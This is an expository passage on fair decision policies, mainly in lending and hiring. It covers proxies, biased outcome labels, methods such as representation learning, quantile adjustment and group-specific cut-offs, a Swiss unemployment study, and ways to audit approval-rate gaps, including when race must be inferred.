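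The designer can also label a variable as a proxy that should not affect the decision. This use of "proxy" is narrower because it involves a judgement as well as a correlation. Labelling proxies leads to a different default position from labelling resolving variables. A sceptic objects to every influence of the attribute unless it passes through a resolving variable. Under the benevolent view, every influence is acceptable unless it passes through a forbidden proxy.

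Even under the benevolent view, deleting a forbidden proxy may not be enough. Suppose the sensitive attribute is ethnic origin, and a lender decides that living in a certain district (P = 1) should not count against anyone. Local employers avoid people from the district, which shortens their employment records X by two years on average. If the lender deletes P and scores people on X, residents still lose two years' worth of points on average. A score of the form aP + bX removes this effect if a − 2b = 0, which gives b(X + 2P). The lender therefore has to keep the district in the formula to add the two years back.

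To make the correction, the lender must know how much the district itself shortens the records. The difference between residents' records and everyone else's doesn't measure this, because part of it may come from discrimination by ethnic origin wherever people live. The sceptic's version also requires the formula to include ethnic origin, in order to cancel its unjustified influence on X. Otherwise, the lender generally can't remove that influence without also removing influences that the designer accepts.

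Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that statistics on the data alone generally can't show whether an unjustified influence exists. They construct two causal histories that produce identical data and the same optimal score. In one history, the attribute affects the outcome only through a resolving variable, and the score is that variable. In the other, the score combines a different variable with the attribute. A sceptic would accept the score in the first history and reject it in the second, but no test of the data can distinguish the two histories.

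### Is a predictive variable always legitimate?

Lenders often reply that a variable is legitimate if it predicts repayment, whatever else it correlates with. This argument has some merit because, as Tenev notes, a loan that the borrower can't repay may do more harm than a refusal. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet Sharma reports general agreement that using the scores is not disparate treatment.

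But the argument would also justify using gender itself. Gillis points out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from setting prices by gender, even if gender helps predict default. If predictive value doesn't justify using gender openly, it can't be enough to justify using a variable that merely stands in for gender.

A lender may also overestimate how predictive a variable is. In the blind regression, X had a weight of 1.5, but a third of that came from gender. A defence of using X should therefore rest on the weight that remains when gender is in the model. Even this isn't enough if the variable measures different things in different groups, as in the example of college and ability. Decision policies face a further difficulty, because a variable can predict a student's later salary without predicting how much the loan would change it.

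A narrower version of the reply still holds despite these objections. Income, accurately measured, may affect repayment in the same way for men and women and keep its weight when gender is in the model. A lender that uses income is then responding to a real difference in risk. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is morally acceptable for a lender to use differences that other people's discrimination created. Predictive accuracy can't resolve this, because income predicts repayment just as well for people whom employers underpaid as for anyone else. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* describes the literature as at an impasse over what counts as explainable variation and what counts as discrimination.

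A variable may correlate with race because of earlier discrimination, faulty measurement or, often, both. Gillis observes that data may show the correlation without showing which of these caused it.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

We have assumed so far that the outcome reliably measures how well things went. If past decisions distorted the recorded outcome, a variable can predict it very well because it helps to reproduce the distortion.

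Tenev tested this with about 2.07 million real mortgage applications. He randomly changed some of the lenders' approvals of Hispanic and Latino applicants to refusals, which doubled the group's refusal rate. He then trained a model to predict the resulting decisions from ordinary information, such as credit score, income, debts, property type and county, but not ethnicity.

| | Refused, Hispanic or Latino | Refused, others |
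|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Model with ethnicity averaged out | 13.5% | 6.7% |

The model without ethnicity reproduced most of the added bias. Averaging over ethnicity, as Pope and Sydnor propose, removed much of it but did not bring the refusal rate back to 9.5%. The rate was likely to stay somewhat above 9.5% in any case, because Tenev set the cut-off to match the higher overall refusal rate in the altered data.

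*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* supports the explanation that proxies transmit the bias. The researchers falsified a growing share of the recorded outcomes and removed the strongest proxies one by one. The falsified outcomes caused less unfairness in the model when the remaining proxies were weaker.

Past decisions can distort the outcomes used in policy learning, even though these are not normally past approvals. Suppose a bank's staff recorded a default as soon as a woman missed one payment, but gave men two more months to catch up. Loans to women would then look less profitable than they were, and a policy that maximises recorded profit would make too few of them. The policy depends on the difference between outcomes with and without a loan, and this error affects only outcomes with a loan, since only people with loans can default. If the records understated women's outcomes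 by the same amount in both cases, the error would cancel out.

Some outcomes are decisions by other people. In the child-abuse hotline example of Nabi and colleagues, one outcome is whether the authorities later separate the child from the family. Race may have influenced that decision, so their method restricts the effect of race on outcomes as well as on the hotline's actions. It estimates a distribution as close as possible to the real data but without the forbidden effects, and learns the policy from that distribution.

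The records alone may not show that a correction is needed. In the regression example, the two-point advantage of men over women with the same X could be real, or it could come entirely from how staff recorded the outcomes. Either way, the blind regression gives X a weight of 1.5. Tenev could measure the bias only because he had added it himself.

The right correction also depends on how the bias arose. In another experiment, Tenev changed approvals to refusals in the neighbourhoods with the highest shares of Hispanic and Latino residents, whatever the applicant's own ethnicity. A model without ethnicity again reproduced much of the bias, although it had the applicant's county rather than the neighbourhood. Averaging over county as well as ethnicity worked well, but it discarded any legitimate information in the county and required knowing that location was the source of the bias.

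## How can a policy be made to satisfy the requirement?

Blindness is easy to achieve because, as Bian and colleagues note, the analyst can use an existing learning method and exclude every policy that takes the sensitive attribute as an input. Equal action rates are harder to achieve because the remaining covariates still differ between the groups. To equalise them, a designer can transform the covariates before learning the policy, change what the learning method maximises, or adjust the decisions afterwards.

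### Training a network to hide gender

FairPol, the method of Frauen and colleagues, turns each applicant's covariates X into a new set of numbers Φ(X), called a representation, which should help to predict the outcome but contain no information about gender. If this succeeds, a policy that receives only Φ(X) gives men and women the same distribution of approval chances. Such a policy is also blind, because Φ is a function of X alone, so it meets both parts of their definition of action fairness.

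The method starts with three neural networks, which are adjustable formulas with many parameters. The representation network turns X into Φ(X). The outcome network predicts Y from Φ(X), and the gender network predicts S from Φ(X) by giving each gender a probability. Training works with three quantities, called losses, which are better the smaller they are:

L_Y = (1/n) Σ (Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ)²

L_S = −(1/n) Σ log gᵢ(Sᵢ)

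L_conf = −(1/n) Σ ½ [log gᵢ(man) + log gᵢ(woman)]

The sums run over the n applicants. For applicant i, Ŷᵢ is the predicted outcome and gᵢ(s) is the probability that the gender network assigns to gender s. The outcome loss L_Y is small when the predicted outcomes are accurate, and the sensitivity loss L_S is small when the gender network assigns a high probability to each applicant's true gender.

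The confusion loss L_conf is smallest when the gender network gives both genders a probability of 50%. Each applicant then adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with 1.20 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, whichever gender gets the 90%. The loss must also penalise confident errors, because predictions that are always wrong reveal as much about gender as correct ones.

Training alternates between two updates:

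1. With the gender network fixed, the computer slightly adjusts the representation and outcome networks to reduce L_Y + γ·L_conf.
2. With the representation fixed, it slightly adjusts the gender network to reduce γ·L_S, so that this network picks up whatever traces of gender remain.

The weight γ determines how much accuracy in predicting the outcome the designer gives up to hide gender. If γ is 0, nothing removes gender from the representation. If it is very large, the representation may lose most of what predicts the outcome. Frauen and colleagues set γ to 0.5 in their main experiments.

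After many rounds, the computer freezes the representation and trains a fourth network, the policy. This network takes Φ(X) and returns a probability of approval, and the computer sets its parameters to maximise the estimated policy value. The estimate may use gender, so the lender needs gender data for training but not for deciding on new applications.

If the gender network is too simple to detect some pattern that reveals gender, that pattern can remain in Φ(X) and the policy can use it. In the simulated loan data of Frauen and colleagues, the restricted policies still depended on gender, about a tenth as much as the unrestricted policy did.

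Another weakness, which they don't discuss, is that the outcome loss rewards predicting the outcome, while a policy needs an estimate of how much the action changes it. Suppose engineering students do well with a loan and badly without one, the reverse is true of arts students, and half of each group received loans in the past. Both groups then have the same average outcome, so nothing in the first stage rewards keeping the subject in the representation, although the lender should use it to decide who gets a loan.

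### Comparing people with their own group

Bearth and colleagues use a transformation that needs no neural network. It replaces a person's value with the value found at the same rank in the whole population:

Ã = F_A⁻¹(F_{A|S}(A, S))

Here A is a covariate such as income, not the action. The inner function, F_{A|S}, gives the person's rank within their own group, from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. The outer function, F_A⁻¹, returns the value at that rank among all applicants. The formula comes from the statisticians Johndrow and Lum, who showed that it changes the values as little as possible while giving every group the distribution of the whole population.

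Suppose five women and five men apply for a loan, with these yearly incomes:

| Position within own gender | Women's income | Men's income | Adjusted income, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Second | 32,000 | 48,000 | 40,500 |
| Middle | 28,000 | 42,000 | 34,000 |
| Fourth | 24,000 | 36,000 | 28,500 |
| Lowest | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The woman on 28,000 and the man on 42,000 each have the median income in their group. The median of all ten incomes is 34,000, so both get this value. A lender that approves everyone with an adjusted income of at least 34,000 will approve three women and three men. Any other cut-off would also give equal approval rates, because the ranks have the same distribution in both groups. The adjustment doesn't change anyone's rank within their gender.

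With a yes-or-no covariate, many people tie, and the computer gives each of them a random rank from the range the tie covers. In the earlier example, 30% of the men and 60% of the women lack a long employment record. Men without one get ranks between 0 and 0.3 and men with one get ranks between 0.3 and 1, while for women the boundary is 0.6. If the lender approves ranks above 0.3, it approves everyone with a record and half of the women without one, which is the top-up rule.

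The method becomes less reliable with several covariates. In the earlier example, each man has either a savings account or a credit card but not both, and each woman has both or neither. Adjusting each variable separately changes nothing, because savings accounts and credit cards are each as common among men as among women, so a policy that approves people with exactly one of the two still approves every man and no woman.

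Johndrow and Lum adjust the variables one after another. The analyst first ranks people on savings accounts within each gender, and then on credit cards among people with the same gender and savings answer. In the example, everyone in such a subgroup has the same answer on cards, so the second step replaces those answers with random ranks and the pattern disappears. But real data have many covariates, some continuous, so few people match on all of them and these ranks are very hard to estimate. Bearth and colleagues therefore adjust each covariate separately and accept that some dependence may remain.

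The method then learns a policy tree, a short series of questions such as "Is this person older than 31?" that ends in a recommended action. A tree built on adjusted values is hard to read because an adjusted income of 34,000, for example, has no obvious meaning. The method therefore converts each threshold back into original units, separately for each group, using the inverse function F_{A|S}⁻¹. An income threshold at the middle rank becomes 28,000 for women and 42,000 for men. If many people are exactly at the threshold, a lottery sends a fixed share of them, say 80%, down one branch and the rest down the other.

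The converted tree shows that the policy is not blind. A woman who earns 36,000 gets the loan, while a man with the same income does not. This was already true of the tree with adjusted values, but there the difference was hidden in the data.

### Penalties and constraints

Instead of transforming the data, the designer can change what the computer maximises. One way is to subtract a penalty for unequal rates:

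V(π) − λ · |P(A = 1 | S = man) − P(A = 1 | S = woman)|

Another way is to set a limit on the gap and maximise V(π) among the policies that stay within it. These can lead to very different policies. Take the 1,000 men and 1,000 women again, and suppose that a loan earns the lender 100 on average if the borrower has a long employment record and loses it 50 if not. If the policy has to be blind, the lender has options such as these:

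| Policy | Approval rate: men / women | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only those with a record | 70% / 40% | 55 |
| Also approve two in three of the others | 90% / 80% | 40 |
| Approve everyone | 100% / 100% | 32.5 |

If the penalty is less than 0.75 for each percentage point of the gap, the lender keeps the first policy. A larger penalty makes it approve everyone. No penalty makes the compromise in the middle better than both of the others, but limiting the gap to ten percentage points selects it. Bian and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that optimising a weighted sum of objectives can miss some of the best compromises when the permitted policies don't form a convex set, as is typical of neural networks. They avoid this by minimising the largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum.

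The gap in approval rates is also hard for a computer to work with, because it changes only when someone crosses the line between refusal and approval. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, say that earlier methods replace the gap with a smoother measure related to the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the score. But zero correlation doesn't guarantee equal rates. In the earlier example of women with middling grades and men with high or low ones, gender and grades are uncorrelated, yet a cut-off just above the middle approves half of the men and none of the women.

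### Different cut-offs for each group

A designer can also leave the fairness requirement out of the learning step and correct the results afterward. The lender first estimates the benefit of a loan for each applicant, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, S]. It then sets separate cut-offs for men and women so that it approves the same share of each.

If the lender may use gender, the best way to reach equal rates is to consider women and men separately and approve those with the highest expected benefit in each group, whatever share of the group it approves. Lipton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for predictions, building on earlier work by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. The most accurate way to narrow a gap in the unrestricted decisions is to approve the highest-scoring women who were refused and refuse the lowest-scoring men who were approved. The result still holds if the rates only have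 to be roughly equal, or if the lender can make only a fixed number of loans.

If the number of loans is not fixed, the lender also has to choose the common approval rate. Raising it slightly means approving a few more men and a few more women, so the lender should stop when the expected benefits at the two cut-offs, weighted by group size, add up to zero. For example, if the groups are equally large and the outcome is profit, the lender might approve women whose loans are expected to lose up to 5 and refuse men whose loans are expected to earn less than 5.

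Cut-offs on a final score also avoid the problem with savings accounts and credit cards, because the lender has to equalise only one number, however many covariates go into the score.

Sometimes the decision is a number, such as a salary offer, and the whole distribution of offers should be the same for both groups. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, cite a formula for this that is close to the quantile adjustment. It finds the rank of a person's predicted value within their own group, then averages the two groups' predicted values at that rank, weighted by group size. If the incomes in the table above were predicted salaries, the middle person in each group would be offered 35,000, halfway between 28,000 and 42,000. Of all the ways to give both groups the same distribution, this one has the smallest average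 squared error.

Cut-offs that equalise the rates in old records won't do so exactly for new applicants. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, therefore add a safety margin. If the permitted gap is five percentage points and the margin is two, their algorithm searches for the smallest correction that reduces the gap in the records to three. The true gap then stays within five points with a probability that the designer chooses, whatever the applicants are like. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of records, but with the constants in their formula it falls below five points only when there are more than ten million records for each group. Hou and Zhang say that they did not look for the tightest possible value, but a lender could hardly use the formula as it stands.

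### The Swiss study

Bearth and colleagues tested quantile adjustment on the records of 64,262 people aged 24 to 55 from German-speaking cantons of Switzerland who were registered as unemployed in 2003. A policy could assign each person to no programme or to one of five kinds, including vocational and computer courses. The outcome was the number of months the person was employed during the 31 months after the programme began.

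The sensitive attributes were gender and nationality, which make four groups: Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women. The trees could use age, previous earnings and whether the person had a degree. The researchers used 40% of the sample to fit a model of the outcomes, another 40% to learn the policies, and the remaining 20% to compare the policies. As in any such study, the results depend on the assumption that no hidden factor affected both the caseworkers' assignments and later employment.

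The study used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the assigned programme was associated with group membership. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of programmes and 1 if the association is perfect. In the table below, the readable trees are those whose thresholds were converted back into the original units.

| Policy | Months employed | Cramér's V | Share in computer courses |
|---|---|---|---|
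| Caseworkers' actual assignments | 14.528 | 0.065 | 1.4% |
| Everyone to a computer course | 17.873 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Tree using gender and nationality | 17.909 | 0.459 | 79.9% |
| Tree without them | 17.882 | 0.266 | 88.5% |
| Readable tree, covariates adjusted | 17.884 | 0.087 | 87.0% |
| Readable tree, covariates and estimated outcomes adjusted | 17.882 | 0.077 | 80.8% |
| Estimated best programme for each person | 18.174 | 0.097 | 62.9% |
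| The same, estimated outcomes adjusted | 18.152 | 0.028 | 62.0% |

Deleting gender and nationality lowered the association from 0.459 to 0.266, and adjusting the covariates lowered it further to 0.087. Adjusting only the estimated outcomes, while the tree still used the original covariates, barely helped (0.248). A statistical test still clearly rejected independence for the adjusted trees, presumably because the separate adjustments left some joint dependence. The caseworkers' own assignments had a weaker association with group membership than either of the readable trees.

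Bearth and colleagues conclude that fairness reduced performance very little in this application. The adjusted tree performed as well as the tree without gender and nationality, and only 0.025 months worse than the tree that used them, which is less than a day. But sending everyone to a computer course is perfectly fair by this measure, and it came within 0.036 months of the best tree. Because a tree of this kind gains so little by choosing between programmes, a fairness requirement couldn't reduce its performance much. The small loss therefore reflects a setting where one programme suits nearly everyone about equally well, and it would be a mistake to expect the same in lending.

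The policy that picks the estimated best programme for each person is more informative because it gained 0.3 months, or about nine days, over sending everyone to a computer course. Adjusting it reduced this gain by only 0.022 months. However, the policy is too complicated for a caseworker to follow, and like all the learned policies in the table, it ignores capacity. These policies put everyone in a programme, whereas the caseworkers placed only about a quarter of the unemployed in one.

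The small average change also hides larger changes for some people. Bearth and colleagues compared the tree without gender and nationality with the readable tree in which they had adjusted both the covariates and the estimated outcomes. They grouped people in the evaluation sample into clusters by how much each person gained or lost. Two clusters lost, one by an average of one month and the other by more than two months. Together they contained 577 people, about 5% of the total. The clusters that gained contained 595 people, with gains of similar size.

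The researchers repeated the analysis with employment in later periods, when course attendance no longer kept people out of the labour market. The trees then divided people more evenly between vocational and computer courses. For months 13 to 24, the association was 0.263 for the tree that used gender and nationality and 0.379 for the tree that did not, so deleting the attributes increased it. Adjusting the covariates reduced the association to 0.024, and the test no longer rejected independence. The adjusted tree was slightly less effective than the tree without the attributes, with 7.778 months of employment against 7.782.

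### Why equal rates conflict with blindness

Quantile adjustment and group cut-offs equalise the rates by treating people with the same covariates differently. In the Swiss study, the readable tree that adjusts both covariates and estimated outcomes first splits people by gender and nationality. It assigns most people under 31 to a computer course, and older people only if their previous earnings were above a threshold. That threshold differs most between Swiss men and foreign women.

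Bearth and colleagues write that the sensitive attributes must have no direct effect on the assignment, but in the converted tree they do have one. The formal definition of action fairness they give allows this effect. Whether it is legal depends on the country and the type of decision.

One way to try to avoid the problem is to use gender to train the policy but withhold it when the policy is applied, as FairPol and many methods with penalties do. Lipton and colleagues call such methods "disparate learning processes" and argue that they bring unequal treatment back indirectly.

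When the covariates completely reveal gender, a policy can infer gender from them and do anything that a policy with access to gender could do. Income reveals gender in the loan data that Frauen and colleagues simulated to test FairPol, because it lies between −1 and 0 for one gender and between 0 and 1 for the other. A network could learn to add 1 to every negative income, so that −0.3 and 0.7 become the same number. That number is the person's rank within their own gender, so the network would perform the quantile adjustment without receiving gender as an input.

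More often, the covariates only partly reveal gender. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. The women had 5 years of experience on average and the men 11, and the employer had always hired on experience alone. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but greater on average among women. They trained a hiring rule with a published method that limits the association between the rule's decisions and gender during training. The rule hired women and men at nearly equal rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired several men with too little experience because theirs was long.

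Suppose women have, on average, six years less experience than men and hair that is 12 centimetres longer. A gender-blind rule can make up for the average gap in experience by adding half a year for each centimetre of hair. A woman with 12 years of experience and 5 centimetres of hair then scores 14.5, while a woman with 8 years and 25 centimetres scores 20.5. A rule that used gender openly would add six years to every woman's score and leave the more experienced woman ahead.

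They also tried the method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so to simulate discrimination, the researchers changed a quarter of the women's admissions to refusals. The other covariates predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Without a fairness requirement, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate.

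The training method raised this ratio to at most 77.6%. It also turned 43 admissions into refusals, including those of 5 women whose covariates were more typical of men. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with less than one percentage point lower accuracy. On five public datasets, separate cut-offs were also better at a given level of accuracy in most cases, and they brought the ratio to about 100% on four of the five.

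All the experiments used the same training method, which relies on an approximation, and the discrimination in the admissions data was artificial. A better blind method might therefore not have these defects.

Divol and Gaucher show that this hope is mistaken. They prove that even the best possible blind prediction with equal distributions depends on an estimate of the sensitive attribute, and that in general it does not preserve the order within groups. They also cite an earlier proof of a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. The reason is easiest to see if one writes the difference between women's and men's approval rates under a blind policy as

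E[π(X) · Δ(X)], where Δ(x) = P(woman | x) / P(woman) − P(man | x) / P(man)

Δ(x) is positive if an applicant's covariates make it more likely that the applicant is a woman, and negative if they make it less likely. To raise women's approval rate with the least loss of expected benefit, a blind policy should approve applicants whose expected benefit plus λ·Δ(x) is above zero, with λ just large enough to close the gap in approval rates. This lowers the threshold for everyone whose covariates are typical of women and raises it for everyone else.

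Suppose half of the applicants are women, and the correction gives 10 points to an applicant whose covariates make it certain that she is a woman. An applicant with a 90% probability of being a woman gets 8 points, and one with a 50% probability gets none. A woman whose covariates give her only a 10% probability of being a woman loses 8 points. With separate cut-offs, she would have received the same help as every other woman. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that with several sensitive attributes, the correction is likewise a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group.

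Divol and Gaucher show that when a lender using one of the best blind rules raises its threshold, it may also approve an applicant it would have refused at the lower one, even though it approves fewer people overall. This would be difficult to explain to an applicant.

Hou and Zhang add that strict fairness limits reduce a rule's predictive value much more when the rule must be blind to gender. In their main case, equal approval rates among people who would repay, the correction λ stays bounded as the permitted gap shrinks if the rule may use gender, but can grow in inverse proportion to the gap if it may not. When gender is hard to predict from the covariates and the limit is strict, a blind rule may lose nearly all of its predictive value.

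*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) interprets equal treatment as requiring that a model's internal logic not depend on group membership, directly or indirectly. A policy that rewards long hair in order to hire more women fails this test, even though it is not given applicants' gender.

There is still a case for blind methods. As Divol and Gaucher point out, the law may forbid using the attribute in decisions, or the lender may not know it when someone applies. The lender then can't use separate cut-offs, even if they would work better. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) develops a method for this situation and notes that earlier methods had only partial theoretical support.

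A lender that has to be blind can still choose its covariates carefully. Lipton and colleagues warn that these methods reward adding covariates that predict gender but not the outcome, because they make the rates easier to equalise. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) raises the concern that the resulting incentives could lead such methods to amplify the injustice they are meant to correct. If long hair helped women to get hired, for example, women with short hair would have a reason to conform to the stereotype. The lender can prevent this by removing irrelevant covariates before training. The correction then has to come from relevant covariates, such as experience, and the policy will make less use of them.

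## How can anyone tell whether a policy meets the requirement?

A lender that has trained a policy for fairness still has to test it, because training can leave some dependence on gender. Blindness, equal action rates and full independence need different tests, and a policy can pass one and fail the others.

To test for blindness, an auditor changes only the gender in an applicant's file and checks whether the chance of approval changes. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) writes the condition as c(x, 0) = c(x, 1) for all x, where c is the decision rule and the second entry is the sensitive attribute. The condition has to hold for all x because a swap in one file can miss a violation. For example, the top-up rule treats men and women differently only if they lack a long employment record, so a swap in the file of someone who has one would reveal nothing. If the policy involves a lottery,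 the auditor has to compare the chances of approval directly or estimate them by running each version of the file many times.

When the file has no field for gender, auditors can swap the applicant's first name instead, as researchers have done with language models that screen job applications. This shows whether the name changes the policy's decision. The swap can't show the effect of a gap in employment, because both versions of the file contain the same gap.

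An auditor who has only a list of past decisions can also test for blindness by regressing the decisions on gender and the covariates. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the regression includes everything a blind model uses, it will correctly find no effect of gender, however unequal the approval rates are. If some covariates are missing, the estimate can be too high or too low. Online lenders' models often use thousands of covariates that outsiders never see.

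To test for equal action rates, an auditor needs only the share of each group that the lender approved. To test for full independence, the auditor must compare the groups' full distributions of approval chances. For every cut-off, the auditor compares the share of men and the share of women whose chance of approval is above it, then records the largest difference across all cut-offs. In the earlier example of women with middling grades and men with high or low ones, the approval rates are equal, but half of the men and none of the women have a chance above 60%.

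| Test | Record rule | Top-up rule | Rule based on grades | Same chance for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap gender in every kind of file | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Compare approval rates | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Compare distributions of chances | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Under Frauen and colleagues' formal definition, a policy is action-fair only if it passes both the swap test and the comparison of distributions.

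### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the rate difference:

P(A = 1 | S = man) − P(A = 1 | S = woman)

The record rule approves 70% of men and 40% of women, a difference of 30 percentage points. The rate ratio, or adverse impact ratio, is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's, which here is 0.57.

In US employment law, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, and lenders' auditors have also used it. Its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's legal office objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*).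 The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination laws, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the EEOC expected no effect on how other agencies apply the guidelines.

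Whatever its legal status, the ratio is a flawed measure because it depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (2026) sorted mortgage applicants into clusters with similar finances and flagged groups with a ratio below 0.80. In one cluster, lenders refused 25% of Black applicants and 9% of the comparison group. The audit did not flag this because the ratio of the approval rates is 0.82, although lenders refused Black applicants almost three times as often. The ratio can also be low when the difference in rates is small. An employer that hires 3% of men and 2% of women has a ratio of 0.67, but the rates differ by one percentage point. An auditor should therefore report both groups' rates, not just a ratio.

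If the sensitive attribute is age, dividing people into two groups wastes information. The auditor can instead rank applicants by age and by their chance of approval, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 if older applicants always have better chances, −1 if they always have worse ones, and about 0 if there is no steady trend. But chances can depend on age even when the correlation is 0. For example, it is exactly 0 if applicants aged 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 have chances of 20%, 60%, 90%, 60% and 20%.

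Cramér's V, which Bearth and colleagues used in the Swiss study, works with any number of groups and actions. It compares the number of people in each combination of group and action, O, with the number one would expect under independence, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of people and k is the number of groups or the number of actions, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the record rule approves 700 men and 400 women, where independence would give 550 of each. This makes χ² about 182 and V about 0.30. V can't be negative, so it doesn't show which group the policy favours.

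### How much could be chance?

Suppose a lender approved 55% of men and 50% of women. If there were 1,000 applicants in each group, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000)

or about 0.6 to 9.4 points. The ratio is 0.91, well above four-fifths, yet the data are hard to reconcile with equal rates. With 200 applicants in each group, the interval runs from about −5 to 15 points, so the same gap proves nothing. It doesn't prove that the policy is fair either, because a gap of 10 points would also fit the data. To pin the difference down to within two points either way, the lender would need about 4,800 applicants in each group.

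An approval ratio can mislead if it is reported without the size of the group. In one cluster of the mortgage audit, the ratio was 0.62 for applicants of two or more minority races and 0.65 for Asian applicants. The first group had 63 members. Lenders approved nine of them, and six more approvals would have closed the gap. Even if lenders had used the comparison group's approval rate, they would have approved nine or fewer about 6% of the time. The audit examined 45 groups, so we could expect two or three such results from luck alone. The second group had 1,075 members, too many for luck to plausibly explain its ratio.

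Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because tiny differences become statistically significant. In the Swiss study, a standard test rejected independence for one adjusted policy with a V of only 0.028, while another measure, the Bayes factor, favoured independence. The analyst therefore has to judge separately whether a gap is real and whether it is large enough to matter. The analyst should also measure the gap on people whose records were not used in training, as Bearth and colleagues did, because a method that equalises the rates in its training data will look better there than elsewhere.

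### When nobody recorded the attribute

All these tests require the auditor to know each applicant's group. US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires it. They may ask applicants to volunteer it for compliance checks, but *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) warns that optional questions about sensitive attributes produce a biased sample, since some people have good reason not to answer. Employers may also keep fewer records, because in July 2026 the EEOC proposed to abolish the reports in which they give the race and sex of their staff. The law firm Seyfarth notes that employers must still file these reports until there is a final rule.

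Auditors therefore often infer race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). As *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) presents it, the formula is

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | area)

Suppose six in 10,000 minority people have a certain surname, compared with two in 10,000 majority people. An applicant with this surname is 75% likely to belong to the minority if half of local residents do, and 43% likely if a fifth do. The census data behind the method often undercount minorities and omit many of their rarer surnames. The formula also assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each race, which is wrong if relatives live near each other.

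The US consumer finance regulator used this method in its case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million in 2013. Critics objected that the method exaggerated racial gaps, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why. In its example, a rich area has 70 majority and 30 minority applicants, and a poor area has the reverse. The auditor knows only where each person lives.

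One option is to give everyone their most likely label, so that the whole rich area counts as majority and the whole poor area as minority. Another is weighting, which counts each person in the rich area as 0.7 of a majority applicant and 0.3 of a minority applicant. The first and last rows below are cases from Chen and colleagues.

| Approved in rich area: majority / minority | Approved in poor area: majority / minority | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with weighting |
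|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 80% / 70% | 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Labels exaggerate the gap because they count successful minority applicants from the rich area as majority, and unsuccessful majority applicants from the poor area as minority. Weighting gives the right answer if people in the same area have the same chances whatever their race. It understates the gap if the majority does better within each area, and overstates it if the minority does.

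Chen and colleagues then took about 17 million real mortgage applications that recorded race and inferred each applicant's race from their address alone. Labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Labelling only people whose race seemed fairly certain increased the overstatement and, at a threshold of 90%, left 63% of applicants without a label.

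Using inferred race in a regression can also make auditors overstate or understate the gap between groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race, to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. The method for inferring race labelled 32% of the Black voters as white. By stated race, the average monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for white voters. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the measured gap to $1.71. But both the errors and the premiums also depended on where people lived, so the gap by inferred race was $3.42.

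An auditor can get a better estimate by assuming that, within each race, a person's surname is unrelated to approval. Suppose half of the applicants have surnames that give them a 20% probability of belonging to the minority, and the lender approves 60% of them. For the other half, the probability is 80% and the approval rate is 42%. Extending a straight line through these two points to probabilities of 0% and 100% gives approval rates of 66% for the majority and 36% for the minority. The gap is 30 points, whereas weighting would have given 11. This estimate is right only if the assumption holds, which it rarely does when addresses are used instead of surnames. In the first row of the table, a line through the two areas gives an impossible gap of 250 points.

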